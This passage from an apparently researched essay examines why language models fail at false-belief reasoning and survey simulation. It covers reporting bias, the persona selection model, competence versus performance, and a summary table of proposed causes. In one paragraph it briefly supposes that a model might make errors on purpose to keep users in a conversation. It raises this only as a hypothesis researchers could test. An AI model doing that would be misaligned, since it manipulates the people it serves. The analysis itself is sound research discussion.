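Reporting bias could help explain the trouble with transparent containers. Hardly anyone would write that a woman looked at a clear bag of popcorn and recognized the popcorn, which is the step Pi and colleagues had to add for GPT-4. Reporting bias may also explain why the shortcut about old places works so well. If someone moves an object while its owner is out, the story is usually worth telling because the owner is wrong about where the object is. These are guesses about the training text, but researchers could check them by counting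 such stories in openly available text collections.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* compared people with 41 language models on the same stories, which gives some idea of what can be learned from text. People answered 82.7 percent of the questions correctly, while the best model reached 74.5 percent and the models averaged 56.4 percent. The word "thinks" influenced people about as much as it influenced many of the models, so people could in principle have picked up this bias from language. But people's answers depended more than any model's on whether the character had seen the object being moved. According to Rivière and colleagues, OLMo 2 scored above chance only after training on orders of magnitude more language than a person encounters in a lifetime.

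People may therefore learn about other minds partly by watching and interacting with others, and text is only a partial substitute for that experience. The comparison doesn't prove this, because people might also be better at learning from the same evidence.

In surveys, selective text should cause the largest errors for people who write little and for behaviour that people seldom write about. Pew's twins did especially poorly for people who rarely use the internet, and Park's predicted choices in economic games no better than guessing the average choice would. But Pew also found large errors for Republicans, many of whom use the internet, and the models in SimBench did comparatively well on a large survey of Africans. The amount a group writes evidently does not reliably predict the size of the error. The language may matter more. All the evidence Andreas reviewed was in English, and he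 expected models' inferences about writers to be weaker or absent in languages with little training text.

### Mistakes that no person would make

Some errors don't resemble those of any particular kind of person. Assistants have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and have given bizarre answers to well-known riddles with a detail changed. Marks and colleagues think these errors are compatible with the persona selection model, even though it describes the Assistant as a human-like character. In their view, the errors result from the network's limited ability to portray that character.

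"The Persona Selection Model" compares this to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. The digits could also be a coded message to readers that has nothing to do with the character. Only the coded message would be a problem for the persona selection model, because in the other two cases the author is still portraying the character as well as possible.

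When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that the equation was correct. Its reply then called the equation incorrect, reversed itself and apologized. A lack of arithmetic ability can't explain the mistake, since the model had already reached the right answer. Marks and colleagues suggest that it was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one as a character who knows the answer and another as a character who says "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick questions.

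The account can attribute almost any error to ignorance, an intended mistake or contradictory directions. Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour extremely unlike that of any human or fictional character would be evidence against the persona selection model. But if limited skill can always explain such behaviour, it is weak evidence against the model. To test the account properly, researchers would have to specify in advance which errors limited skill should cause.

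Researchers could, for instance, have the model play a mathematician, a schoolchild and a shopkeeper. Errors from missing skill should persist across all three, while errors that belong to a character should change. Researchers could also use a probe to check whether the network contains the right answer when its output is wrong. If it does, ignorance is a less likely explanation, though contradictory directions could still explain the error. The most damaging result would be a pattern of errors that persisted across characters and served a purpose none of them had, such as keeping the user in the conversation.

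The account also predicts that such errors will become rarer as models improve at the relevant skill. If models kept making them despite easily doing the same task in other settings, limited skill would be a poor explanation. The evidence so far is mixed. Reasoning models have corrected many mistakes about beliefs, but greater reasoning effort made o3-mini worse at recognizing when characters were right.

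Even if the account is correct, it doesn't explain why a model lacks a particular skill. The small reward, unfamiliar material, missing labels and selective text might explain that, so they don't conflict with the account.

### Lacking an ability or failing to show it

Psychologists distinguish between competence, which is what someone can do, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. The difference can be large for language models. Andreas describes results from TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered truthfully about 38 percent of the time. The rate rose to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave information about the questions, so the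 score with the ordinary prompt understated the model's competence.

Some people take failures on altered false-belief tasks as proof that the ability is missing, and they can point out that the failures are systematic. Someone who understands beliefs but loses track of a story should make mistakes in both directions, but when the containers were transparent, GPT-4 mostly chose the misleading label. Ullman's argument about multiplication also supports their view.

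However, Hu and colleagues point out that altered stories also require other abilities, such as physical reasoning. McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts for their puzzles, and they conclude only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that the models can't do the harder ones. To establish that a model can't do something, researchers would need to try the prompts most likely to bring out the ability.

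However, a prompt can supply the ability it is supposed to reveal. Gu's instruction to think about what each person was aware of greatly improved GPT-4o's performance without stating what anyone knew, so the gain reflects an ability the model already had. Pi's added sentence about recognizing the contents, by contrast, gave GPT-4 the inference it had been missing.

Researchers can also look for an ability that is too weak to produce many right answers. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* measured how much a model's probabilities changed depending on whether the character had seen the move. In 14 of the 41 models, they shifted in the right direction by more than chance would explain. A model can show such a shift and still rank the wrong place first, in which case a pass-or-fail score would record only the failure. The other 27 models may have had no such sensitivity, or too little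 to detect with stories from only 12 scenarios.

Failures on altered tasks are therefore good evidence that a model lacks a reliable, general ability to track beliefs. They are much weaker evidence that it cannot track beliefs at all, unless researchers also rule out other difficulties in the story and try prompts that direct attention without giving away the answer. The next table compares the evidence so far for each proposed cause.

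| Proposed cause | What it predicts | Evidence that fits | Evidence against, or still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking beliefs reduces the loss very little | It develops late, after simpler shortcuts, and needs both a large model and a lot of text | Larger OLMo 2 models improve late in pretraining and rely on the word "thinks" | Models learn many rarer facts, and some skills may depend on others more than on frequency |
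| Models favour familiar tasks and likely answers | Accuracy falls when a task is rare or its answer is unlikely, even for reasoning models | Ciphers and other puzzles, the drop on altered stories, and the default effect in Peng's twins | It is hard to measure how common a social situation is, and some rewording helps without making a story more familiar |
| Beliefs and aims have no labels, and context and computation are limited | Models recover obvious traits better than subtle ones, and labels, space and extra steps help | Success with sentiment and political views, and gains from reasoning on belief stories | Small networks recover simple hidden causes without labels, and much longer profiles help only a little |
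| Text leaves out many people and much behaviour | Errors are largest for people who write little and for things nobody bothers to mention | Errors for people who are rarely online, and the missing step from seeing to recognizing | Large errors for Republicans, good results on a survey of Africans, and no count of the relevant stories |
| The model attempts a human-like character but lacks the skill to portray it | Strange errors persist across characters and become rarer as the relevant skill improves | Many errors about beliefs disappear in newer models | The 3 + 5 contradiction needs a separate explanation, and the account fits almost any error after the fact |
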